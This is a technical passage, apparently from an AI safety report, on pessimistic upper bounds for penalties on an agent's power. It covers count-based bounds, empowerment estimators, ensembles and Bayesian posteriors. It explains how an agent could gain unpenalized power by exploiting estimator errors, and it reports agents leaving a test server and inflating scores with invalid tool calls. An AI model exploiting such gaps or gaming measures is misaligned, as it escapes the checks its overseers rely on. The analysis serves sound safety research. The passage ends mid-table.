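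These results guarantee accuracy only for returns from the start of an episode. Jin and colleagues' algorithm can ignore any state that the agent has almost no chance of reaching (below about one in 20 million in the example above). Such a state hardly affects the expected return from the start, but an agent that reaches it may have a great deal of power and very little data about it. Upper bounds based on counts are still valid there, but they are so high that the agent will refuse almost every action except doing nothing.

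### What the counts assume

The proofs assume that the agent has a complete list of states and actions. The distributions in a confidence region cover only listed states, so they give no probability to a kind of control the designer never thought of. UCRL2's proof also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent control and permanent lockout. The discounted version doesn't need this second assumption.

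The transition probabilities also have to stay the same. If an administrator changes the access rules tonight, we can't use 300 failed runs of the maintenance command to predict whether it will work tomorrow. Jaksch and colleagues handle a limited number of changes by restarting the algorithm at growing intervals. Each restart discards the old counts, so the charge for the command would go back to 0.7.

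Finally, a failure should count only if the agent would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials with no recorded side effects, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The tries must also resemble the agent's current situation. If the command works only during office hours and the state description leaves out the time, 300 runs at night will produce a low charge for a powerful daytime action. An agent that gains reward from low charges has a reason to collect such runs, so it should not control which runs count.

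### When states never repeat

In a large environment, almost every count is zero. Radji and Maillard (2026) point out in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* that in a continuous space the probability of visiting the same state twice can be zero. An agent that counted exact states would then apply the maximum penalty to nearly every action, however much experience it had. Any practical replacement for exact counts has to apply experience from one state to similar states.

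One way is to use pseudo-counts, which come from a model that predicts how likely each observation is. If the model gives an observation probability ρ before seeing it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ·(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar observation barely changes the model's prediction, so its pseudo-count is high. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that the pseudo-count is exactly the true count plus one for a simple model that starts with one imaginary sighting of each of four observations. Neural networks have no such exact relation. If an administrator's credential looks like hundreds of harmless ones, the model may give it a high pseudo-count, and the agent will take it with almost no penalty.

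*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes another way to estimate visit counts, using networks trained to predict random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose each visit to a state comes with a coin flip worth +1 or −1. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n flips, and its square is 1/n on average. We can therefore estimate n from the size of the predictions, though the estimate again depends on how well the networks generalize across similar states.

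Other methods make the similarity assumption explicit. If the transitions depend linearly on a known list of features, confidence regions in feature space can replace counts. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a reward-free method of this kind that needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes for d features, regardless of the number of states. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that theorists have extended such guarantees to more general models, but that the resulting methods are not computationally efficient.

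Radji and Maillard use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, to calculate how much a new observation would reduce uncertainty. If the agent visits one state n times and the noise variance is 1, the remaining variance there is 1/(n + 1). Its square root shrinks like the usual count bonus. Nearby states share some of the reduction, and a length scale sets how far it spreads. An exact calculation would take time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so they approximate the kernel with random features and prove a bound on the resulting error. The proof doesn't show that states the kernel treats as similar are actually similar. If the length scale is too long, harmless logins would reduce the penalty for dangerous ones.

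In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to estimate optimistic values directly. They start with a fixed random network and train a second one to cancel its output on the states and actions the agent has visited. The remaining output measures novelty, and a third network adds up the novelty the agent could reach in later steps. The optimistic value is the ordinary estimate plus a multiple of this total. In a small regression test, a plain ensemble of ten networks lost its uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, while a random network designed around a kernel kept it. The full method explored more widely and earned more reward than strong alternatives. The researchers also checked that uncertainty was high in unfamiliar states and rose with the actual error. They did not test whether the true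 attainable utility rarely exceeds the estimate, which is the stricter condition a power penalty needs.

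## Upper bounds on empowerment

Unlike a penalty on attainable utility, empowerment doesn't require a list of auxiliary goals, which makes it attractive when nobody can say which goals matter. But researchers built most empowerment estimators for agents that maximize empowerment, and these estimators tend to underestimate it.

For example, an agent might control a valve with two commands, open and close. The valve ends up in the commanded position 90% of the time and in the opposite position otherwise, wherever it was before. If it never failed, its position would give 1 bit of information about the command. The failures remove 0.469 bits, so the agent's empowerment is 0.531 bits.

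### Why the usual estimates come out low

To calculate empowerment exactly, one needs the transition probabilities and has to go through every sequence of actions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both by training a decoder, a neural network that looks at the resulting state and guesses which action the agent took. For any decoder q,

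Empowerment(s) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | s, s′)]

H(A) is the entropy of the agent's choice, its unpredictability in bits, and E is the average over actions and their outcomes. The two sides are equal only if the decoder gives the true probabilities and the agent randomizes its actions optimally. For the valve, a decoder that correctly puts 90% on the matching command gives 0.531 bits. A half-trained decoder that puts 70% on it gives 0.36 bits, and an untrained one that always puts 50% on it gives 0.

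A lower bound suits an agent that seeks empowerment, because the agent won't chase control it doesn't have. When empowerment is penalized, however, a lower bound can leave some of the agent's power unpenalized. The agent also gains reward by moving to states where the decoder is inaccurate, which are likely to include unfamiliar ones. Training a network to predict the state from the action instead doesn't help, because this also gives a lower bound, as *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) points out.

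Contrastive methods, which train a network to pick out the one real outcome among K candidates, are also limited by the number of candidates. Even a network that always picks correctly has only distinguished one item from K, so the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 7 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that the contrastive score is a lower bound on mutual information, and notes that the bound is loose whenever the true value is above log K.

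### How much information a sample can prove

No cleverer lower bound can avoid this kind of limit. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any rule that turns N samples into a number B. Suppose that for every possible distribution, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and any N of 50 or more, with probability at least 0.96,

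B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

The units are nats (natural logarithms), and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A million samples can certify at most 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ samples.

The proof uses the birthday problem. If a variable has so many possible values that none appears twice in a sample of N draws, the sample looks just like one drawn from a few times N² equally likely values. The entropy of that second distribution is only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A rule that must be right for every distribution has to allow for the second one.

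In an experiment with 128 samples per training step, the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, but the contrastive estimate stayed at its cap of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. An agent's empowerment can plausibly exceed this cap, since 20 steps with ten possible actions each allow up to 66 bits (46 nats). For a single valve or login, the cap hardly matters, but the estimate is still a lower bound, and a pessimistic estimate of power needs an upper bound.

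The theorem does not rule out upper bounds. McAllester and Stratos show that upper bounds on entropy are much easier to get. Any predictive model's average log loss is at least the true entropy, and if the loss has a known maximum, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N. But mutual information is a difference of two entropies, and subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, as with the Q-values in AUP. Their estimator does this subtraction. It came close in the experiment, at 104.2 nats, but it also returned −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs of news articles, whose mutual information should be zero.

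The entropy of the outcomes is an upper bound on the mutual information between actions and outcomes, but only for the way the agent chose its actions while the data were collected. Empowerment is the maximum over every way it could choose them. For example, if the agent has never sent the "open" command, a record of closed valves doesn't put an upper bound on its empowerment.

### EELMA

Song and colleagues, who ran the login experiment described earlier, presented an estimator called EELMA at ICML 2026. It works on the text that a language-model agent reads and writes. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and EELMA trains two contrastive scores on these lists. The first measures how well the current observation predicts an observation a random number of steps later, and the second measures how well the current observation and action together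 predict it. The estimate is the second score minus the first, averaged over the agent's runs.

The researchers tested EELMA in two text games where they could also calculate the true values by counting, a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. When the same state could appear in different words, EELMA was more accurate than plain counting. Its typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting.

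A rank correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order, so an estimator that reported half of every true value would still score 1. Each of EELMA's two training objectives is a lower bound, but the final estimate is a difference of two learned scores, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. The errors in the two scores cancel only if training is perfect and the number of candidates grows without limit.

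EELMA also measures something smaller than empowerment, because it estimates how much information the agent's actions carry under its actual behaviour, not under the behaviour that would carry the most. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives an example in which 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, but if it picks actions uniformly at random, they carry only about 0.08 bits. An agent that could take over a server but so far hasn't would look harmless for the same reason. EELMA's score for a language model in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, although the grid offered the same options.

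In realistic tests, EELMA's score was sometimes high for reasons other than skill at the task. The score tracked average reward well in three of the four domains of WebArena, a set of simulated websites (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). But one model scored high on the simulated Reddit while doing its tasks badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test server for outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as inflation of a capability measure, though one would want a power penalty to count such behavior. High scores in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, are harder to defend, because small models raised their scores by inventing invalid tool calls that returned varied error messages.

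### Counting, and guessing without the action

The simplest upper bound comes from counting action sequences. With A actions per step and n steps, there are Aⁿ sequences, so empowerment is at most n·log₂ A bits. It is also at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. For the valve, both bounds are 1 bit.

These bounds need no data, but they are often loose. Jung and colleagues calculate three-step empowerment in a small taxi world with six actions. There are 216 possible action sequences, so the bound is log₂ 216, or about 7.8 bits, while the values they plot run from about 2.2 to 4.0. The bound is also the same in every state, so a penalty on the change in empowerment would be zero for every action if it were computed from the bound.

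Communications engineers have a better one, because empowerment is mathematically the capacity of a channel. Let Pₐ be the distribution of outcomes after action a, and let Q be any reference distribution over outcomes, which amounts to a forecast made without knowing the action. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Pₐ‖Q) = Σ Pₐ(s′)·log₂(Pₐ(s′)/Q(s′)) measures how badly Q forecasts what follows a. If the agent picks action a with probability p(a), and P̄ is the resulting overall distribution of outcomes, then

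I(A; S′) = Σ p(a)·D(Pₐ‖Q) − D(P̄‖Q) ≤ max over a of D(Pₐ‖Q)

The inequality holds because a divergence is never negative and an average never exceeds a maximum. The right-hand side doesn't contain p(a), so it covers every way the agent could choose its actions. The best Q makes the bound exact:

Empowerment = min over Q of max over a of D(Pₐ‖Q)

For the valve, a forecast of 50% open gives 0.531 bits, the true value. A forecast of 60% open gives 0.33 bits for the "open" command and 0.79 for "close", so the bound is the larger value, 0.79. A forecast of 70% open gives 1.15 bits, which is worse than the 1-bit bound from counting the two commands. If a search for the best Q stops too early, the bound is too high, which errs on the side of caution.

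The bound is infinite if the forecast Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen. Requiring Q to give every outcome a probability of at least some small η prevents this. Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024) show in *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* that the best bound under this requirement is at most 2η nats too high per possible outcome. With 100 possible outcomes and η = 0.0001, the total error is at most about 0.03 bits.

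These bounds assume that the agent fixes its actions in advance, as most definitions of empowerment do for action sequences. However many commands the agent sends to the valve, the last one still fails one time in ten. An agent that checks the valve and repeats a failed command once gets the position it wants 99% of the time, which corresponds to 0.92 bits. A correct bound for fixed commands can therefore be too low for an agent that reacts. *Directed Information* (2026) extends the reference-distribution formula to channels with feedback, where the sender sees each output before choosing its next input.

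### Bounds from data

The divergence bound requires the outcome distributions, but an agent usually has only samples. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals that hold at any sample size for variables with finitely many values. One of its examples has the same probabilities as the valve, with each command sent half the time. From 100,000 samples, the simplest 95% interval ran from 0.382 to 0.685 bits, and a version that takes account of the observed frequencies ran from 0.516 to 0.551 bits. The simple formula needs about 6,600 samples before its upper end drops below 1 bit, the bound that counting gives.

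These intervals apply to one fixed way of choosing actions, which is the best way for the valve but not in general. Egger and colleagues derive an interval for the capacity itself. They work with the reference distribution because only one reference distribution is best, whereas several quite different ways of choosing actions may be equally good. Their interval is wide in small cases. For the valve, 100,000 samples give a margin of about half a bit, which puts the upper end slightly above 1 bit.

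A tighter bound uses a confidence region around each action's outcome distribution, as in the previous section. The bound is the largest divergence from Q within any of these regions. Suppose the agent has sent each command 500 times, with 50 failures per command. Kullback-Leibler regions that jointly hold with 95% confidence allow a failure rate as low as 6.5%. If Q assigns 50% to each outcome, the upper bound is 0.65 bits, however the agent chooses commands.

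| Upper bound on the valve's empowerment (true value 0.53) | Samples | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | none | 1 |
| Divergence from a 60% forecast | probabilities known | 0.79 |
| Divergence from a 50% forecast | probabilities known | 0.53 |
| Simple interval for mutual information | 100,000 | 0.69 |
| Interval using the observed frequencies | 100,000 | 0.55 |
| Divergence with confidence regions | 1,000 | 0.65 |
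| Divergence with confidence regions | 100,000 | 0.54 |

For images or text, neural networks have to replace the counts, and the guarantee is lost. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Capacity Upper Bounds*, Häger and Agrell (2022) train one network to produce the reference distribution and another to estimate the divergences. Their results on several standard communication channels were close to the capacity or to the best known lower bounds. But they warn that the result may not be a true upper bound, because the second network estimates each divergence from below.

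Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) designed the upper bound in *CLUB* for minimizing mutual information, a task for which they note lower bounds are unsuitable. The bound is guaranteed to hold if the distribution of outcomes given the action is known. If a network has to learn that distribution, the guarantee holds only when the network is accurate enough. The bound can also be loose. For the valve with known probabilities, it gives 1.27 bits, which is looser than the bound from counting the commands.

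The agent is unsure about the transition function, which gives the distribution of outcomes for each action. A valid upper bound on empowerment therefore depends on what the agent assumes about its world models.

### A valve with swapped wires

Suppose now that the valve never fails, but an electrician may have swapped its two wires. Under one world model, "open" opens the valve and "close" closes it, and under the other, the commands do the reverse. The agent gives each model probability one-half. Its empowerment is 1 bit under either model. But if it averages the two models before calculating, each command opens the valve with probability one-half, and the calculated empowerment is 0.

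Averaging the models first can never overstate the average. For any fixed way of choosing actions, mutual information is a convex function of the transition probabilities, so the empowerment of an averaged model is at most the average of the models' empowerments. Calculating empowerment separately for each model and then taking the average, or the maximum, gives the right answer of 1 bit here. (Attainable utility can suffer from the same effect.)

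The zero is defensible for the first command, because an agent that doesn't know the wiring can't use that command to choose the valve's position. But once it has sent the command and looked at the valve, it knows the wiring and has full control. A penalty based on the averaged model would let the agent acquire the valve without being penalized.

If the agent is 90% sure that the wires are not swapped, the averaged model is the same as the model of the valve that fails one time in ten, which gives 0.531 bits. More data won't necessarily correct this estimate. A log of 100,000 commands sent to many perfectly reliable valves, a tenth of them wired backwards, looks the same as a log from a faulty valve if it doesn't record which valve received each command. The interval of 0.516 to 0.551 bits would be narrow but wrong, because the agent could control every valve completely.

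Methods that learn a single model can make this mistake. Jung and colleagues learn the transitions with Gaussian processes, which give a variance for every prediction, and calculate empowerment from those predictions. The variance grows far from the data, and the calculation treats it as noise in the world. This makes the predicted outcomes of different actions overlap more, so estimated empowerment tends to fall where the agent knows least.

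*Empowerment Under Uncertainty*, by Obst, Weigend and Graf, treats uncertainty as something to seek out. Its exploring agent earns a reward for the mean of its estimated empowerment plus a multiple of the variance. Subtracting this sum instead would give a kind of pessimistic penalty. It would not catch the swapped wires, though, because the variance comes from a spread of candidate actions within one learned model, not from disagreement between models. The method also sets the reward to zero wherever the mean is very low, which would remove the penalty for the valve altogether.

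### One button, one bit

Amodei and colleagues' objection to penalizing empowerment applies even when the estimate is perfect. An agent with their button, which cuts the power to a million houses, has exactly 1 bit of empowerment, so pessimism about the wiring cannot justify a higher estimate. If the agent had a separate switch for each house, it would have a million bits.

Their other example, in which someone writes down everything the agent does, applies to most computer networks, because servers routinely log commands. If the log is part of the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different outcome. Empowerment is then n·log₂ A everywhere, so the penalty is the same for an administrator's credential as for a useless one. The designer can leave the log out of the outcomes that count, but has to make the same choice about everything else the agent might affect.

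The button is harder to deal with because it can lead the agent to make the worse choice. Suppose a task requires the agent to take control of either two desk lamps with separate switches or the button. The lamps give the agent 2 bits of empowerment and the button gives it 1, so an agent penalized for empowerment would choose the button.

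## Ensembles of learned models

When neural networks replace counts, a single network's estimate doesn't show how wrong it might be. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of networks, called members, on the same task with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The members should agree closely where the data are sufficient to determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so the agent can use the spread of their estimates as a measure of its epistemic uncertainty.

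### The maximum, or the mean plus a margin

The members can be world models or networks that estimate auxiliary Q-values directly. For member j, the charge for action a is

cⱼ = |Qⱼ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, ∅)|

The agent then uses either the largest cⱼ or the mean plus k standard deviations. Subtracting within each member, as in the joint bound, cancels any uncertainty that affects acting and doing nothing equally.

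If the agent uses the maximum, the number of members determines how cautious it is. The middle column of the table shows how far the largest estimate lies above the mean on average when errors are independent and normally distributed. The right-hand column returns to the credential example. It assumes that each member independently settles on one of the two world models, choosing the dangerous one with probability 0.1. (An ensemble is in this sense a rough substitute for an exact Bayesian posterior.)

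| Members | Average height of the maximum above the mean, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one member holds world model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 99.5% |

Suppose exactly one of ten members holds world model 2. The mean charge is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The maximum charge is 0.7, which stops the agent from taking the credential for a reward of 0.3. Adding one standard deviation to the mean gives a charge of 0.28, which is too small to stop the agent, but adding two gives 0.49, which is enough. If no member holds world model 2, the charge is 0 under either rule, however large k is.

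The margin is useful because the ensemble members may all be wrong in the same direction, and their disagreement roughly indicates where that could happen. If their errors were independent and averaged to zero, the agent would hardly need a margin, because the mean of 50 members would have only about a seventh of a single member's typical error.

### Several estimates, several goals

AUP's auxiliary goals give the agent a list of Q-values for each action, as an ensemble does, but the standard deviation across that list mostly measures how different the goals are. More data won't shrink it, because different goals should have different Q-values even when the agent knows exactly how its world works. An ensemble's estimates for a single goal should agree once the agent has that knowledge.

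Adding goals, as some AUP experiments did, makes the penalty less likely to leave out a kind of power, while adding ensemble members makes the agent less likely to underestimate its power to pursue a given goal. Doing both could require 300 value networks, with ten ensemble members for each of 30 goals.

The agent could use the same ten world models for all 30 goals, though it would have to plan for every goal in every model. It could then also use the tighter bound, which takes a single worst model for all the goals. With separately trained value networks, the agent has to take the worst estimate for each goal separately, because the third network for the payroll goal and the third for the mail goal don't describe the same world.

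### What offline reinforcement learning found

Most of the evidence on ensembles comes from offline reinforcement learning, where methods deliberately underestimate value, whereas a pessimistic estimate of power is deliberately high. The results show whether disagreement between the models helps to identify unfamiliar actions, but not how often an upper estimate covers the true value, because researchers judge these methods mainly by the agent's return.

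*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) extends SAC, a standard algorithm that uses the smaller of two networks' value estimates, to use the smallest of N estimates. An, Moon and colleagues tested this version, SAC-N, on 18 datasets from simulated running and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. SAC averaged 16.2 and SAC-N averaged 84.5. CQL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, lowers the values of unrecorded actions and averaged 73.7. During training on one of the datasets, the networks disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, as the method requires.

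Some of the hopping datasets needed 200 to 500 networks. An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates rise and fall in the same directions around a recorded action. If the cosine similarity between any two networks' slopes is at least 1 − ε, then in some direction a small step of size x from the recorded action produces a variance of at most about x²ε/D, where D is the number of action dimensions. The networks then give similar estimates for actions missing from the data. In a power penalty, the corresponding danger is an action that differs only slightly from a familiar harmless one, such as the same command with a new argument.

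Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that makes the networks' slopes differ more. It averaged 85.2 and needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopping datasets. The two methods differed more on a dataset of only 5,000 recorded steps of a human-controlled robotic hand turning a pen, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1.

More recent methods adjust the size of the margin. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) starts from the smallest estimate and subtracts α standard deviations. This improved a standard offline algorithm's average score by up to 11.8% on data from untrained agents, 4.3% on data from partly trained ones and 6.5% on expert data. The best α was 1, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, so a designer has to tune it for each kind of data.

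Their method also reduced the disagreement between networks, which they consider an advantage. For a power penalty, less disagreement would be a good sign only if the estimates had become more accurate, because the agent gets no warning when the networks agree on a wrong answer.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) calibrates ensemble disagreement against held-out data. It measures how far each held-out state's value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then finds a threshold that a chosen share of these errors fall within, and divides the ensemble's standard deviation by that threshold. A result above 1 marks a state as poorly covered. This technique, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

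UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine datasets, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on, 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC. In single runs, removing the calibration cut its score on one hopping dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. A fixed penalty of one standard deviation scored 77.4 on a walking dataset but only 13.7 on that hopping dataset, and no penalty at all did better on both, with 82.5 and 58.1. (The same paper lists a score of 40.8 for SAC-N on another hopping dataset, where An and colleagues had reported 100.3, so large ensembles may be hard to reproduce.)

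The calibration guarantee is narrow. Upadhyay notes that the threshold only rescales the disagreement and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular state, and that its coverage holds at the moment of calibration, not throughout training. The held-out steps also come from the same record as the training data, so if nobody in the record used an administrator's credential, the threshold gives no information about the models' error on steps that use one.

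*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) compares three ways to choose which combinations of action values an agent should treat as possible. SAC-N takes the worst value for each action separately, even if no single network gives all those values. The second method keeps each network's values together, and the third uses an ellipsoid that captures how the values vary together. Bounding power involves the same choice between separate and joint bounds. With little data, tighter sets of combinations usually did better. On 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated lunar lander, SAC-N scored 69, keeping each network's values together scored 74, and an ellipsoid covering 90% of the estimates scored 97.

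In their simplest environments, ellipsoids covering 90% of the estimates generally did at least as well as ones covering all of them, probably because they left out extreme networks. Leaving out outliers could be a mistake in a power penalty, however. In the credential example, the one network in ten that holds world model 2 is an outlier, but it is the only one that is right if the credential belongs to an administrator.

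### Shared training targets

A value network's training target for an action is the reward plus γ times an estimated value of the next state. In an ensemble, each member can use its own estimate of that value, or all members can use a single cautious estimate computed from the whole ensemble. SAC-N, EDAC, and Soffair and Katz's method all use a shared target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that a shared pessimistic target can produce estimates that are too optimistic.

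They analyse very wide networks that estimate the value of a fixed policy. A matrix C describes how the networks generalize, meaning how much a change in the target for one recorded action moves the estimates for others. Let e be the errors that one member inherits from its random starting weights, and σ the standard deviations of those errors across members. Repeated rounds of training multiply these by

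B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The method is supposed to lower its estimate below the ensemble's ordinary mean by a margin of

- B·σ with a shared target
- √(average over members of (B·e)²) with separate targets

The margin with separate targets is a standard deviation, so it is never negative. A shared target can produce a negative margin, because raising a network's estimate in one place sometimes lowers it in another, which can put negative numbers in C. In 221 of 1,000 randomly generated toy problems, the shared-target margin had the wrong sign for at least one action.

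The same failure occurs if the shared target is the mean plus one standard deviation, so that every round adds σ instead of subtracting it. The calculation is linear, so the final estimate is the ordinary mean plus B·σ. Wherever B·σ is negative, the supposed upper bound lies below the mean, and this would happen in the same 221 toy problems.

For example, suppose the members' standard deviation is 0.1 for a familiar action and 0.5 for an unfamiliar one. Suppose also that each increase of 1 in the unfamiliar action's estimate lowers the familiar action's estimate by 0.4 after discounting. With a shared target, the familiar action gains its own margin of 0.1 but loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so its supposed upper bound is 0.1 below the mean. With separate targets and independent errors, its standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22, so its upper bound is 0.22 above the mean. An agent that seeks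 low charges would favour actions whose charges were lowered by the shared target.

For attainable utility, the calculation is exact only if the best next actions stay the same as the estimates change, because attainable utility assumes the best policy. The count-based bonuses described earlier also feed optimistic estimates back into their own updates, but they avoid the problem caused by negative values in C because they use transition probabilities instead, which are never negative.

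Separate targets also made a large difference in practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared shared and separate targets, using code that differed by only two lines, on mazes in which a four-legged robot has to combine parts of many recorded paths. With shared targets, the agents failed completely, whether the ensemble had 4 or 64 members. With separate targets, they scored 46.8 and 58.2 on the two hardest datasets with 4 members, and 72.6 and 71.4 with 64. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5.

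Shared targets don't always fail, as SAC-N's results show. But Chenreddy and Delage also warn that training to match a shared target can make all the members give the same estimate, unless the designer stops training early or adds something to keep their estimates different. A power penalty based on their disagreement would then include no margin for uncertainty.

Separate targets take more compute because the members need separate networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that use less compute by having the members share most of their weights, but all three failed in the mazes for most settings. Separate targets guarantee only that the upper estimate is above the ensemble's mean. If the mean is far below the agent's true power, the upper estimate can also be too low.

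### Critics that overestimate danger

The closest experiment to a pessimistic power penalty trains a single network to overestimate the probability of failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, gave simulated robots tasks such as walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it. The robots received a signal only when they failed. A safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of future failure, learned by minimizing

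α·(average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the current policy's actions) + ½·(squared prediction error)

The first part raises the estimates for actions the agent is now inclined to take and lowers them for actions in the record. The weight α sets the size of the overestimate. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate of the probability of failure. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If every estimate is above the threshold, it takes the action with the lowest one.

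This method cut failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the robots earned about as much reward or more. One alternative, a safety critic that measured uncertainty with an ensemble, also brought failures close to zero, but much later than the conservative critic did. Stricter limits on failure led to fewer failures and slower learning.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. The bound equals the designer's limit, plus allowances for sampling error and for the change in policy, minus an amount proportional to the critic's overestimate. A large enough overestimate can therefore offset the two allowances. In practice, some failures occurred even with the limit set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

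The training term would help with the optimizer's curse in a way that a fixed margin doesn't. It raises the conservative critic's estimates for the actions the policy favours, so if an action's penalty were mistakenly low, the policy would start to favour that action and the term would then raise the penalty. If the recorded data consists mostly of inaction, the term would also lower the estimated value of doing nothing. That errs on the side of caution when the agent is measuring a gain in power, because a lower baseline makes the measured gain larger.

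Training the critic to predict power instead of failure would take more than changing the label, though. An agent can gain access rights without anything in its observations marking the event, whereas a fall produces a clear signal. The critic also predicts outcomes under the agent's current policy, so it would give a low estimate for an agent that holds an administrator's credential but currently has no use for it, even though that agent's attainable utility is high. And because the critic learns from real failures, training it to predict power would require letting the agent gain power.

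### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's disagreement can reveal only errors that differ between its members. If all of them learned from a log in which administrators' credentials look like ordinary ones, they may all give the dangerous credential a charge near zero, and then even the largest of 50 estimates is near zero. The pooled valve log could mislead all 50 models in the same way.

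*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. A language model trained on these scores can learn to exploit their errors. The researchers pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same human judgements. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

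Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, and worked best when each member was pretrained separately. Members that shared their pretraining also shared many of its errors. But even separately pretrained members shared some weaknesses. Language models trained on their combined scores wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy, and they overused formulaic answers when the goal was helpfulness. Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean doesn't correct an error that all five members agree on.

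*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this result. It proves that as n grows, the outcome of training on the average of n reward models approaches the outcome of training on the average of all the reward models that the same process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average of all possible models is biased, adding models to the ensemble only brings the outcome closer to the biased one. The paper also shows that the damage from an error can grow exponentially as the designer lets training move the language model further from its original behaviour.

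Their theorem is about averages, but the maximum has a similar weakness. Suppose each member's estimate of a charge has a normally distributed, mean-zero error, and part of the error's variance comes from a component common to all members. The table gives the probability that every member's estimate is too low, in which case the maximum is not an upper bound.

| Members | Nothing shared | Half of the variance shared | 90% of the variance shared |
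|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 31% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 2% | 23% |

When half of the variance is shared, the probability is exactly 1/(N + 1) for N members, so going from 5 to 50 members lowers it from 1/6 to 1/51. When 90% is shared, the same increase helps much less and still takes ten times the compute.

A larger k can make up for shared errors if the designer knows how large they are. When a fraction ρ of the variance is shared and the ensemble is large, the mean plus k observed standard deviations covers the true charge 95% of the time if

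k = 1.645·√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

This gives about 1.6 for ρ = 0.5, 4.9 for ρ = 0.9 and 16 for ρ = 0.99. The designer can't infer ρ from the ensemble's estimates alone, because a shared error moves every member equally and leaves their disagreement unchanged. Finding ρ requires checking the estimates against actions whose effect on power is known, and these actions may differ from the ones that matter most.

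## Bayesian posteriors over world models

The members of an ensemble come without probabilities. If one member in ten finds a credential dangerous, the designer can't tell whether it has noticed a real possibility or just had an unlucky start to training. A Bayesian agent instead gives every world model m a prior probability before it sees any data. After seeing data D, it calculates the posterior probability

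P(m | D) ∝ P(m) · P(D | m)

Here P(D | m) is the probability of the data under model m, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the credential example, suppose the agent finds a log entry that is three times as probable if the credential belongs to an administrator. The odds on world model 2 rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so its probability rises from 10% to 25%.

### Four charges from one posterior

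A posterior gives the agent a whole distribution of possible charges, but the penalty needs one number. The agent could use

- the charge in the averaged model, which mixes all the world models into one, weighted by their posterior probabilities
- the average charge, calculated in each world model separately and then averaged
- an upper quantile, such as the smallest charge that the true one has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding
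- the tail mean, which is the average charge over the worst 5% of the posterior probability

The table applies all four to the credential, with three different probabilities for world model 2.

| Charge for taking the credential | Model 2 at 10% | Model 2 at 4% | Model 2 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
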